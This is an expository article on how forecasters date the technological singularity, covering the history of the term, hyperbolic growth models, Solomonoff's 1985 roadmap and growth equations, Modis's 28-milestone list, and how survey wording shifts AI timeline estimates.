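# Putting a time scale on the technological singularity: milestones, unknown durations and calibration

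## What a date for the singularity refers to

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition after which technological progress, driven by machines, is too fast or too strange to predict from earlier trends. Researchers and futurists have tried to date it since the 1960s. Many draw up a roadmap, an ordered list of future achievements in artificial intelligence (AI) with an estimate of the time between each one and the next. Their dates differ by decades, partly because forecasters often use the word "singularity" for different events.

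### A short history of the word

The usual starting point is Ulam's (1958) obituary, *John von Neumann*, which recalls a conversation between the two men. They discussed how the accelerating progress of technology appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as people knew it could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation and gives no date or mechanism. Later writers often present it as von Neumann's own words, as Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does.

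The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion, a term now used for the feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would work on.

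Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the intelligence explosion with the word "singularity". In a 1983 magazine essay, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which no outside observer can see into. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity and remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking only of ordinary progress. Vinge wrote that this intelligence might come from AI, but that computer networks might also "wake up", people might link themselves closely to machines, or biologists might improve the brain.

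The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), which tied it to the steadily falling price of computing and to a merger of people with machines. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine senses of the word. One is the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers expect.

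Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found three features in all careful accounts: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is a reasonable definition, but it is not much use for dating the singularity because the three need not occur in the same year.

### Three events under one name

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value, as when a formula divides by zero. Some growth formulas have such a point at a particular date. A simple case in Sandberg's survey is the equation

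X′ = g·X^φ

where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is the speed at which it grows, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. With φ equal to 1 the growth is exponential: X doubles in equal times for ever and never becomes infinite. With φ above 1, every doubling of X multiplies the next doubling time by 2^(1−φ), a number smaller than 1. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, and X reaches infinity when that total has run out. This is hyperbolic growth.

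In the table, both kinds of growth begin with a four-year doubling. In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, which corresponds to a φ of about 1.32.

| Doublings completed | Size (start = 1) | Exponential: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: years elapsed | Hyperbolic: length of the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 3.2 years |
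| 5 | 32 | 20 | 13.4 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 40 | 17.9 | 6 months |
| 20 | about 1 million | 80 | 19.8 | 21 days |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 200 | 19.9997 | 38 minutes |
| no limit | infinite | never | 20 | zero |

The total is the sum of a geometric series, 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 years. After two doublings the two cases are still less than a year apart, so an observer with only the early figures could hardly tell which one was under way.

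Acceleration alone does not produce a date at which a growing quantity becomes infinite. If its doubling times were 4 years, then 4/2, 4/3, 4/4 and so on, they would shrink towards zero, but their sum would grow without limit, so the quantity would never become infinite. Kurzweil's model of technological growth, as Sandberg sets it out, behaves in roughly this way. Its growth rate grows exponentially, but the result is still finite at every date.

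Hardly anyone expects any quantity to become infinite. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, called the date at which such a formula reaches infinity the "infinity point", and added that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid. Sandberg compares this to gravity, where Newton's and Einstein's theories both contain infinities but physicists still use them within limits. The model must therefore fail before its infinity date, when some factor left out of the equation takes over. The equation does not show which factor that will be or how long before the date it will take over. In the table's example, a single indispensable experiment that takes a month would break the pattern by the twentieth doubling.

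Vinge's singularity is a different event, the point where "our models must be discarded". In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the strong form of this view with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To predict Deep Blue's moves, a person must play chess at its level, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a mind smarter than any human will do.

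A failure of prediction is hard to date because it depends on who is predicting. Kurzweil expects people to enhance their own minds quickly enough to keep up, in which case the date at which their predictions fail would keep moving later. Prediction can also fail without any superhuman mind. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hamacher in which supply and demand set prices in alternating rounds. Under some settings, prices become chaotic, so small errors in what forecasters know about the present grow exponentially and forecasts beyond a certain time are worthless. Historians would have to establish when forecasting stopped working afterwards, by comparing old forecasts with what happened.

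The automation of AI research is the easiest of these events to observe. It happens when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, so that Good's loop can run without them. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology or chip production. The software loop will probably come first, since its only long delay is training new models. Chip production will probably come last, since it requires new factories. Automated software research may arrive years before an automated chip industry, so a forecaster has to specify which loop a date refers to.

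The relevant evidence also depends on which meaning of the singularity is used. Long historical series of population or economic output can help show whether growth has been hyperbolic, but Sandberg judges that they probably cannot support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Yudkowsky went further and argued that the strong versions of the main ideas contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the future is still predictable and that the new minds leave the pace of progress unchanged.

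One forecaster can consistently hold a different date for each event. In the 2024 sequel *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps to human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity around 2045, and denies that rates of change will ever become infinite. Human-level AI is not quite the same as automated AI research, but a machine that matched people across the board could do that research, so 2029 is Kurzweil's nearest equivalent to a date for automation. The 2045 date is for a change too radical for present minds to comprehend. Solomonoff also separated the events, putting roughly two decades between the first machine with human-level problem-solving and the infinity point.

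### Extrapolating a curve or adding up steps

One of the two basic ways to date a chosen end point is to extend a measured trend until it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the 2045 date this way. Kurzweil combined a hardware trend, which gives the computing power that a thousand dollars will buy in a given year (about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s), with a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. That guess sets the threshold, and changing it can move the date more than any disagreement about the measured trend could.

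Two people could agree on how fast computing improves and still give dates decades apart, as a disagreement reported by Vinge shows. At a workshop in August 1992, a minority of the participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of 1,000 of the power of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the shortfall might be as much as a factor of ten billion. These two figures differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, which makes the difference 93 years. Kurzweil's more recent figure is an improvement of about 11,200 times between 2005 and 2024, or a doubling every sixteen or seventeen months, which reduces the difference to about 32 years.

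Transpolitica adds that hardware curves leave out software, where breakthroughs come irregularly. Neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain, were a fringe subject in AI before 2012 and dominated the field soon afterwards.

The other procedure is to list the achievements that must come before the end point, estimate the time between each and the next, and add up the estimates. Solomonoff's 1985 essay is an early example. Such a roadmap can include a step for which no trend exists, like the discovery of a missing theory. But it requires several guesses, where curve-fitting requires one or two, and the forecaster has to work out how their errors combine. In practice the two procedures mix, since a forecaster may use a hardware curve to estimate the length of a single step.

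### The vocabulary of a dated forecast

A milestone is a stated capability or event whose arrival ends one step of a roadmap. One of Solomonoff's milestones is a computer that can read almost any English text and store most of its content in a form useful for solving problems. A step duration is the calendar time between two successive milestones. If one arrives in 2027 and the next in 2030, the step took three years.

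Nobody knows how long a future step will take, so a careful forecaster assigns probabilities to possible dates. A median of 2035 means that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after 2035. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true date. If it runs from 2029 to 2060, the forecaster usually gives a 10% chance to an earlier date and a 10% chance to a later one.

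That interval extends six years on one side of the median and twenty-five on the other. This asymmetry is normal for durations, which cannot fall below zero but have almost no upper limit. A lognormal distribution captures it. This is a distribution for positive quantities whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and it suits an estimate that may be too high or too low by the same factor. For example, a step with a median of four years might be as likely to take less than two years as more than eight.

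Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem-solving could take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 years much more likely. He gave no percentages and named no distribution, but both ranges have the same geometric midpoint, √50 or about 7.1 years, which is consistent with a lognormal distribution. If 2 to 25 years is the 80% interval of such a distribution, the median is 7.1 years and the wider range has a probability of about 95%. The mean is 11.5 years, because the slow outcomes pull it upwards. If a forecaster reports "the expected time" without saying whether it is the median or the mean, readers could misread the estimate for this one step by more than four years.

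Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events an 80% chance, about eighty of them happen. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but a singularity would happen at most once. Earlier milestones are useful because whether each one arrives when predicted can count for or against the person who dated it.

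### The starting point in December 2026

A forecast made in December 2026 starts after much of the progress toward the singularity has already happened. AI systems write most of the new code at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, they wrote 80% of it in May. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Coding agents, which complete long software tasks on their own, may be close to improving AI systems without human supervision. Until they can, AI research is not fully automated, and current roadmaps try to estimate how long this remaining step will take.

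## Solomonoff's 1985 roadmap to an "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009) trained as a physicist and was one of about ten people at the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes his main achievement as a general theory of prediction in which shorter computer programs count as more likely explanations of the data. His roadmap begins with a general technique for solving all problems, an idea that had captivated him from about the age of 16, according to his wife, Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

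In a five-page essay published in a management journal in 1985, Solomonoff lists milestones, estimates the time between them, and models what happens once machines speed up the work. He added some second thoughts after finishing it. Because the essay is short and gives its numbers, readers can check nearly all of it.

### The milestones and the reasons for each duration

Solomonoff lettered his milestones from A to G. The first had already happened, so he had six to forecast.

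| Milestone | What has to happen | Solomonoff's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth workshop | 1956 |
| B | Researchers find a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years from 1985, with 2 to 25 much more likely |
| C | A machine can usefully work on improving itself | 5 or 10 years after B |
| D | A computer can read almost any English text and use what it has read | The same 5 or 10 years |
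| E | A machine has roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it is meant for | "A few years" after C and D |
| F | Machines match the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G | Machines have many times that capacity | About 11 more years |

The theory in milestone B had to explain how a machine learns, invents and tests new concepts, and stores information in a useful form. It also had to include methods for doing all this on real computers. Solomonoff thought that too few people were working on it. Expert systems, programs that apply many facts and rules about one field, were selling well and drew good graduate students away from theory. The shortage of researchers is a reason to expect a delay, but the numbers 1 and 50 don't follow from it. He presented them as what he felt was possible.

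He called B the most critical bottleneck, and expected C and D to follow fairly quickly. Attempts to build self-improving programs gave little support for this. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself. Hall (2007) later wrote in *Self-improving AI* that such attempts had failed consistently for half a century. Solomonoff was therefore relying on the missing theory to change this.

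For D, he described three lines of work: the study of grammar and meaning, programs that respond correctly to English commands, and machines that learn from simple sentences before moving to harder ones. He wanted to combine them but thought learning was essential. A word's meaning shifts with its context, and he doubted that anyone could program all the shifts by hand.

Solomonoff offered no separate argument for the "few years" from milestones C and D to milestone E. He did mention Japan's fifth-generation computer project as a possible shortcut. The project was trying to put many expert systems into one very large, fast machine, which might produce something superficially like E without a general theory. He expected this approach to run into serious limits if unconscious thought works differently from the conscious reasoning that expert systems imitate.

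The step from E to F mostly involves copying. Training the first intelligent machine would be expensive, but its owners could cheaply transfer the contents of its memory to a second machine. Solomonoff estimated that several thousand creative scientists and engineers at most were behind progress in computer science, and he allowed for 10,000 machines. With hardware prices falling and the first artificial scientists helping, he thought the step should not take much more than ten years.

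For G, he imagined a scientific community about 100 times as large as the existing one. To illustrate the effect, he listed inventions and discoveries of the previous hundred years, including relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, fission power and digital computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

### Adding the steps

Solomonoff never printed the total. If "a few years" means three, the sum is as follows.

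| Step | Shortest (years) | Longest (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To B | 1 | 50 | 49 |
| B to C and D | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| C and D to E | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E to F | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| F to G | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 84 | 54 |
| Date of G | 2015 | 2069 | |

Milestone B accounts for 49 of the 54 years between the earliest and latest projected dates. With Solomonoff's likelier range of 2 to 25 years for B, the projected dates run from 2016 to 2044, and B accounts for 23 of those 28 years.

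B dominates partly because of how Solomonoff stated his estimates. It is the only step he gave a generous upper limit. He wrote that C and D might take "as little as five or ten years", which is closer to two optimistic guesses than to a range, and he gave single figures for F and G. If he had been as frank about the uncertainty in every step, the total range would have been wider and B would have accounted for less of it.

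Readers often see a different range, 2022 to 2076, which comes from a transcriber's notes to an online copy of Solomonoff's essay. The transcriber read "a few years" as ten, which makes both dates seven years later. The transcriber also wrote that B comes 1 to 50 years after milestone A (1956), but correctly counted the dates from 1985.

### A second clock: the price of hardware

The essay also dates the infinity point without using milestone B. Solomonoff guessed that a computer with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand of them would cost $100 billion. He assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, so ten halvings over forty years would cut it about a thousandfold. The 10,000 machines would then cost $100 million in 2025. At a steady $10 million a year, his growth model reaches infinity about eleven years later, in 2036.

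This hardware timetable agrees with the sum of the steps only if B arrives between about 2002 and 2007, which the essay's assumptions don't require. If B had taken two years, C and D five more, and E another three, machine E would have existed in 1995 and milestone F would have been due ten years later, in 2005. At Solomonoff's prices, a machine would still have cost about $310,000 that year, and the full set $3.1 billion. His budget of $10 million a year would have bought 32 machines.

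Slow progress on the theory would instead shorten the step from E to F. If B takes fifty years, C and D ten more, and E another three, machine E appears in 2048. By then the price per machine has fallen to about $180, so all 10,000 cost $1.8 million, or roughly two months of the budget, and the step to F would take months instead of ten years. Because the length of this step depends on when it starts, a forecaster cannot just add ten years to the date for E.

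### The growth model

Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls Solomonoff's model arguably the first formal mathematical model of the singularity. It has two quantities. The size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, is c. The amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both equal 1 at the start. The first equation is

dc/dt = R·x

where R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists. The community grows faster when people spend more or when a dollar buys more. An R of 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the entire human community. The second equation is

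d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The left side is the relative rate at which computing gets cheaper, and it is proportional to the number of computer scientists. Solomonoff chose A so that a community of size 1 doubles x every four years, which makes A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733.

The two equations combine into one. The second is the same as dx/dt = A·c·x, and dividing the first by this gives

dc/dx = R/(A·c)

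or A·c·dc = R·dx. Integrating both sides from the starting values gives

A(c² − 1)/2 = R(x − 1)

From this, R·x equals A(c² − 1)/2 + R, and substituting it into the first equation leaves an equation in c alone:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square produces the infinity because, once c is large, doubling the community makes it grow four times as fast, so each further doubling takes about half as long as the last.

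To find when c becomes infinite, let k = 2R/A − 1. If k is positive, the time is

T = 2·arctan(√k) / (A·√k)

If k is negative, let m = √(−k), and the time is

T = ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)] / (A·m)

| Spending rate R | k | Exact time to infinity (years) | Solomonoff's printed time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.54 | 4.52 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.154 | 11.00 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | −0.885 | 21.38 | 21.51 |

Solomonoff's printed times are five to seven weeks too long, which makes no practical difference. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because even with the smallest budget, human computer scientists keep lowering prices while the machine community is small.

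The middle row is the one he used, since $10 million a year is a tenth of $100 million. The community then grows like this:

| Years from the start | Size of the community | Time for the price of computing to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| 8 | 3.8 | About a year |
| 10 | 11.6 | 4 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | Infinite | Zero |

At the start, the community contains only people. The machines match the people after 5.3 years, when c reaches 2. This is milestone F, and only 5.7 of the eleven years remain after it. The usual sum adds all eleven years after F, so it counts the first 5.3 years twice. Correcting this makes every total date for G about five years earlier.

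Sandberg values such models more for showing how much depends on each assumption than for their predictions. The most important assumption here is that the price of computing falls faster as c grows. If the price kept halving every four years however many scientists there were, the community would be only 4.3 times its original size after eleven years, and would need about thirty years to grow a hundredfold. The feedback therefore shortens the wait for G by nearly two-thirds. Solomonoff's evidence for this feedback is weak, because he had seen only one rate of progress from a community of roughly one size.

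### The infinity and the afterthoughts

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his model produced. He was least confident in its assumption that the price of computing would keep falling steadily. The fall had so far depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then large-scale integration. He could see enough new technologies coming to continue the trend for several more factors of ten, but wrote that beyond those there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

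He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, which would be enough for milestone G. This forecast is only slightly more cautious than predicting infinite growth, because in his equation the community reaches 100 times its original size only six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then the price of computing is already halving every two weeks. If the equation fails before those last six weeks, the hundredfold growth may not happen in time.

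It would probably fail by then. Hall points out that cheaper computing requires physical work, such as building chipmaking equipment and transporting raw materials, and that any of these tasks could become the bottleneck. If a company spent $10 billion a year instead of Solomonoff's $10 million, R would be 100 and the equation would reach infinity in about six months, but a chip factory takes years to build.

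Hall's other objection, that the model would consume infinite resources in a finite time, does not apply to Solomonoff's version. Hall imagines spending a fixed sum on each generation of machines, with generations arriving at ever shorter intervals. Solomonoff fixed the spending per year, so total spending up to the infinity point is about $110 million, while the computing power that a dollar buys becomes infinite.

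Solomonoff added two afterthoughts when it was too late to change the paper. He might have underestimated the price of a brain-equivalent machine by a factor of 3 to 10. With prices halving every four years, that would push his hardware dates back by 6 to 13 years. But he had probably overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and perhaps by much more.

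Solomonoff argued that human scientists share ideas mainly through speech, which carries little information, while the parts of one large machine can share everything they know in detail. He preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room. A machine's scientific output should therefore grow by a much larger factor than its capacity.

Solomonoff noted that the two corrections tend to cancel, but they may not cancel exactly. If the price was ten times too low and the machine a hundred times too large, the net error is a factor of ten and the infinity point moves from 2036 to about 2023. The second afterthought also undermines the growth equation, in which progress is merely proportional to the size of the community, but Solomonoff did not rework the equation.

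### How the hardware forecast turned out

Hall fitted a curve to the price of computing and found that the price had fallen by a factor of 152,000 between 1985 and about 2011. If it had halved every four years, it would have fallen by a factor of about 90. On Hall's curve, the thousandfold fall that Solomonoff expected by 2025 had happened by about 2001.

Solomonoff's starting price was wrong too, if Hall is right about the brain. Hall estimated very roughly that a human-level AI needs 100 trillion operations per second, and that this would cost $1 million in 2013. Following the curve back to 1985 gives a price of about $400 billion, about 40,000 times Solomonoff's figure. Following it forward gives a price of $10,000 in about 2022, which Solomonoff had expected in 2025.

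By Hall's figures, Solomonoff's starting price was off by a factor of tens of thousands and his halving time was more than twice as long as it should have been, but the two errors almost cancelled and his date was right to within three years. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that its inputs were sound.

Özkural (2013), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, measured computing power per watt instead of per dollar. He estimated that a human brain performs about 5 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with about 6 billion for a graphics processor of the time. Chips would match the brain's efficiency in 2023 or 2026, depending on how fast they improved. Like Solomonoff's hardware timeline, this estimates when adequate hardware will exist, but not whether anyone will know how to program it.

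### How the milestones turned out

*Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (Dowe, 2013) collects the papers of a memorial conference for Solomonoff. Two contributors assessed which of his milestones had been reached, and they disagreed. Hall judged that only A had occurred, while Özkural counted B and C as achieved but not D. Dowe's introduction loosely equates the infinity point with machines as smart as humans and puts it between E and F, whereas Solomonoff had put it years after F.

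Computers reached milestone D in the early 2020s with large language models, programs that learn to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing. These models can read almost any English text and use it to solve problems. Solomonoff's steps put D between 1991 and 2045, or between 1992 and 2020 using his likelier range for B, so D came slightly later than the narrower range. He was right that machines would have to learn English, but he expected them to start with a child's simple sentences, while developers train these models on mixed text from the start.

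D came without B, which is the larger surprise, though Hall had expected it. Engineers built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics, and Hall thought that working AI would likewise come before a proper theory of it. Such a theory should let an engineer predict from a learning machine's design how well it will perform. Researchers can now forecast how a language model's average error will fall as they add data and computing power, but they cannot deduce from its design which problems it will be able to solve.

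Özkural's case for counting B as achieved rests on Solomonoff's theory of prediction, from the 1960s, and a general search method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Both are older than the 1985 roadmap, in which Solomonoff still listed B as a future event. Gács and Vitányi also point out that his prediction formula is incomputable, meaning that no program can work out its exact values, so it can serve only as an ideal to guide practical methods. B was supposed to include ways of running the theory on real computers. Solomonoff was still looking for them in a late paper, *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, which set out how to turn the theory into a very general problem-solving machine.

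Whether C has happened depends on how one reads it. Özkural accepted Alpha, a design Solomonoff proposed in 2002, as meeting it, but the milestone requires a machine that can "usefully work on the problem of self-improvement". AI systems that write most of the new code at the leading AI companies seem to meet that description. They do not meet a stricter one, in which the machine improves itself without human supervision.

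Milestone E is just as debatable. It requires roughly human ability in the machine's own fields, which Solomonoff took to be mathematics, science and industrial applications. A system that solves the Navier–Stokes problem has passed that level in mathematics. But someone could reasonably argue that E is still to come until the same machine can also plan a long series of laboratory experiments or take over an engineering project.

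These disagreements lead to very different dates for G. Read literally, the roadmap puts G at least 29 years after B, so if B has still not arrived in 2026, G will come no earlier than 2055. If E arrived in 2026, G follows 21 years later, in 2047. The hardware clock still gives 2036. Even the 2047 date probably allows too long for the step from E to F, because AI companies already run many copies of one model at the same time. Solomonoff allowed ten years to build 10,000 machines, and the data centres for a much larger number already exist.

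## Choosing milestones that can be recognised when they arrive

Hall and Özkural compared Solomonoff's roadmap with the same history and disagreed about which milestones had been reached. This is a serious fault in a roadmap, because a forecaster who can't say when a step ended can't say how long it took, and so learns nothing from it about the remaining steps. To be usable, a milestone must have an observable test and a fixed place in the order, and the next step must depend on it.

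### What a usable milestone needs

A test is observable if people with opposite views about AI would apply it in the same way. Many forecasts concern "high-level machine intelligence", which one survey of AI scientists defined as AI that at least matches an ordinary person in "most human professions". This definition doesn't specify how many professions count as "most", or whether a machine qualifies if it is very expensive to run. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested four thresholds. The machine must handle 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, do each as well as the median worker, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as the worker.

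All four numbers are choices that depend on the milestone's purpose. To study the effect of AI on jobs, Muehlhauser would require the machine to do only 70% of occupations and allow it a year of training, but it could cost no more than a person. The cost threshold alone can move the date by decades. Going from 10,000 times the human cost to parity takes about 13.3 halvings of the price, which would take about 13 years if the price halves every year and 53 years at Solomonoff's rate of one halving every four years.

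A milestone with a fixed place in the order must come after one known event and before another. Burkhardt, in *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"*, counted 147 predictions by Kurzweil and remarked that most describe side effects of progress rather than steps towards the singularity. A side effect can come early, late or never without changing the date of the singularity.

A score on a fixed scale does better on both counts. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of software task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. Anyone can check that forecast against METR's results and track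 progress towards it, since a model's time horizon will pass four hours before it reaches eight.

But nothing in particular begins at eight hours. A milestone is necessary only if the next step cannot happen without it, and this is the hardest requirement to establish in advance. For example, Solomonoff's general theory of problem solving turned out to be unnecessary for a machine that reads English.

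| Candidate milestone | Observable test? | Fixed place in the order? | Necessary for the next step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | No: experts disagree about whether one exists | No: language models came without it | No |
| Eight-hour software tasks at 80% success | Yes | Yes, after four-hour tasks | Unknown |
| A robot that can wire a new house | Yes | No | Not for automating AI software research |
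| AI that can do all the work of AI researchers | Only inside an AI company | Yes, before AI can improve its own software unaided | Yes |

### Twenty-eight milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet

The best-known list of milestones in writing about the singularity covers past events. Kurzweil used it to support his "law of accelerating returns", which Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable*. According to this law, any one technology improves quickly and then levels off, but its successor builds on it and improves faster, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Kurzweil traced the pattern back to the beginning of the universe, partly with this list of 28 "canonical" milestones.

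The list is not originally Kurzweil's. The physicist Theodore Modis had compiled it from thirteen sources and published it in 2002. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, returned to it to see how its predictions had fared. Each milestone is a cluster of events around an average date. These are the last five:

| No. | Main events | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone |
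|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Renaissance, printing press, scientific method | 539 | 316 |
| 25 | Industrial revolution, French and American revolutions | 223 | 123 |
| 26 | Modern physics, radio, electricity, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 |
| 27 | Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 |
| 28 | Internet, sequencing of the human genome | 5 | Not known when Modis made the list |

Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added to the world, where complexity means roughly how hard the world is to describe. He took the importance of a milestone to be the complexity it adds multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it. Rearranged, this gives

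added complexity = importance ÷ years until the next milestone

He then assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important, since all were of the greatest importance. This makes the numerator constant, so only the gaps affect the score. The industrial revolution scores 1/123 and the cluster around 1900 scores 1/50, about two and a half times as much.

Equal importance is hard to defend. It treats the first orangutans, number 11 on the list, as equal to the industrial revolution. It also makes an event's score depend entirely on what came next. If the Internet had arrived in the early 1970s, the transistor and the structure of DNA would have scored twice as high, although they would have been the same events.

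Modis fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve to the running total of complexity. A logistic curve is S-shaped: it looks exponential at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. Each fitted curve implies a date for every future milestone.

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
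| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The second curve is exponential in the milestone's number, not in calendar time. Each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total, as the doubling times do in hyperbolic growth. On this fit, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by the end of 2021.

Modis counted none of the five milestones that the exponential curve predicted. He concluded that the logistic curve is right and that the world is now at its peak rate of change, which will soon decline. His suggested milestone for 2033 is a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a crewed mission to Mars.

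Modis had no test for what counts as a milestone. He judged that nothing since the 1990s compares with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy, but someone else could reasonably count AI systems that read, write and program as a milestone of the early 2020s. The choice between the curves is just as fragile, because they fit the older data about equally well and differ mainly over one recent gap. The exponential curve predicts about 29 years between milestones 27 and 28, but the list has 45. If Modis had added a milestone in 1975 for the microprocessor and the personal computer, that gap would have split into 25 and 20 years, and most of the slowdown would have disappeared.

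A more basic objection is that the list overrepresents recent events, because people know the last few centuries in far more detail than the last few million years and care more about them. The ages on the list are consistent with this bias. Down to number 27, they shrink by an average factor of about 2.1 from one milestone to the next, the same factor as the gaps in the exponential fit. Anyone who names one great event for every halving of age will get gaps that halve as well, whatever happened in history. The curve will then run to infinity close to the list-maker's own lifetime, so a scholar who used the same method in 1500 would have found a singularity due in about 1500.

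Modis defended the list against a different complaint, that galaxies and agriculture do not belong in one series. He found that dropping the first two milestones hardly changes the curves, and argued that keeping only the human ones would not change them much either. Both shorter lists still include the closely spaced recent milestones, so neither answers the recency objection. Combining thirteen sources reduces the effect of any one author's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all thirteen share because they looked back from about the same date.

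### How wording moves the date

Forecasters of future milestones have to rely on a written definition, and small differences in it can affect their forecasts more than everything they know about the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked one random group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

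| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

The 69-year difference makes little sense. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions also excluded work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and concerned what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

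Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, but they offer some possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have pictured physical work only if they read the word "occupation", or may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions. The occupations group had also just estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through hard cases may have made them more cautious. If so, a roadmap may produce later dates than a single question about the same end point, because forecasters have to consider the obstacles one at a time.

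The form of the answer also affected the forecast. Some people gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their combined answers reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two versions equally because they could not tell which was more accurate.

Definitions also get lost when people repeat a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, correctly reports the 69-year difference but attaches the 2047 date to the older definition, a machine that can do the work of most professions as well as a typical person. That is a much weaker requirement than doing every task better and more cheaply, so a reader would reasonably expect it to be met sooner.

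A newer survey used a stricter definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. To qualify, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The milestone is reached when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists. This rule ensures that the question can be settled, but the resulting date is when the panel agrees, which may not be when the capability first appears.

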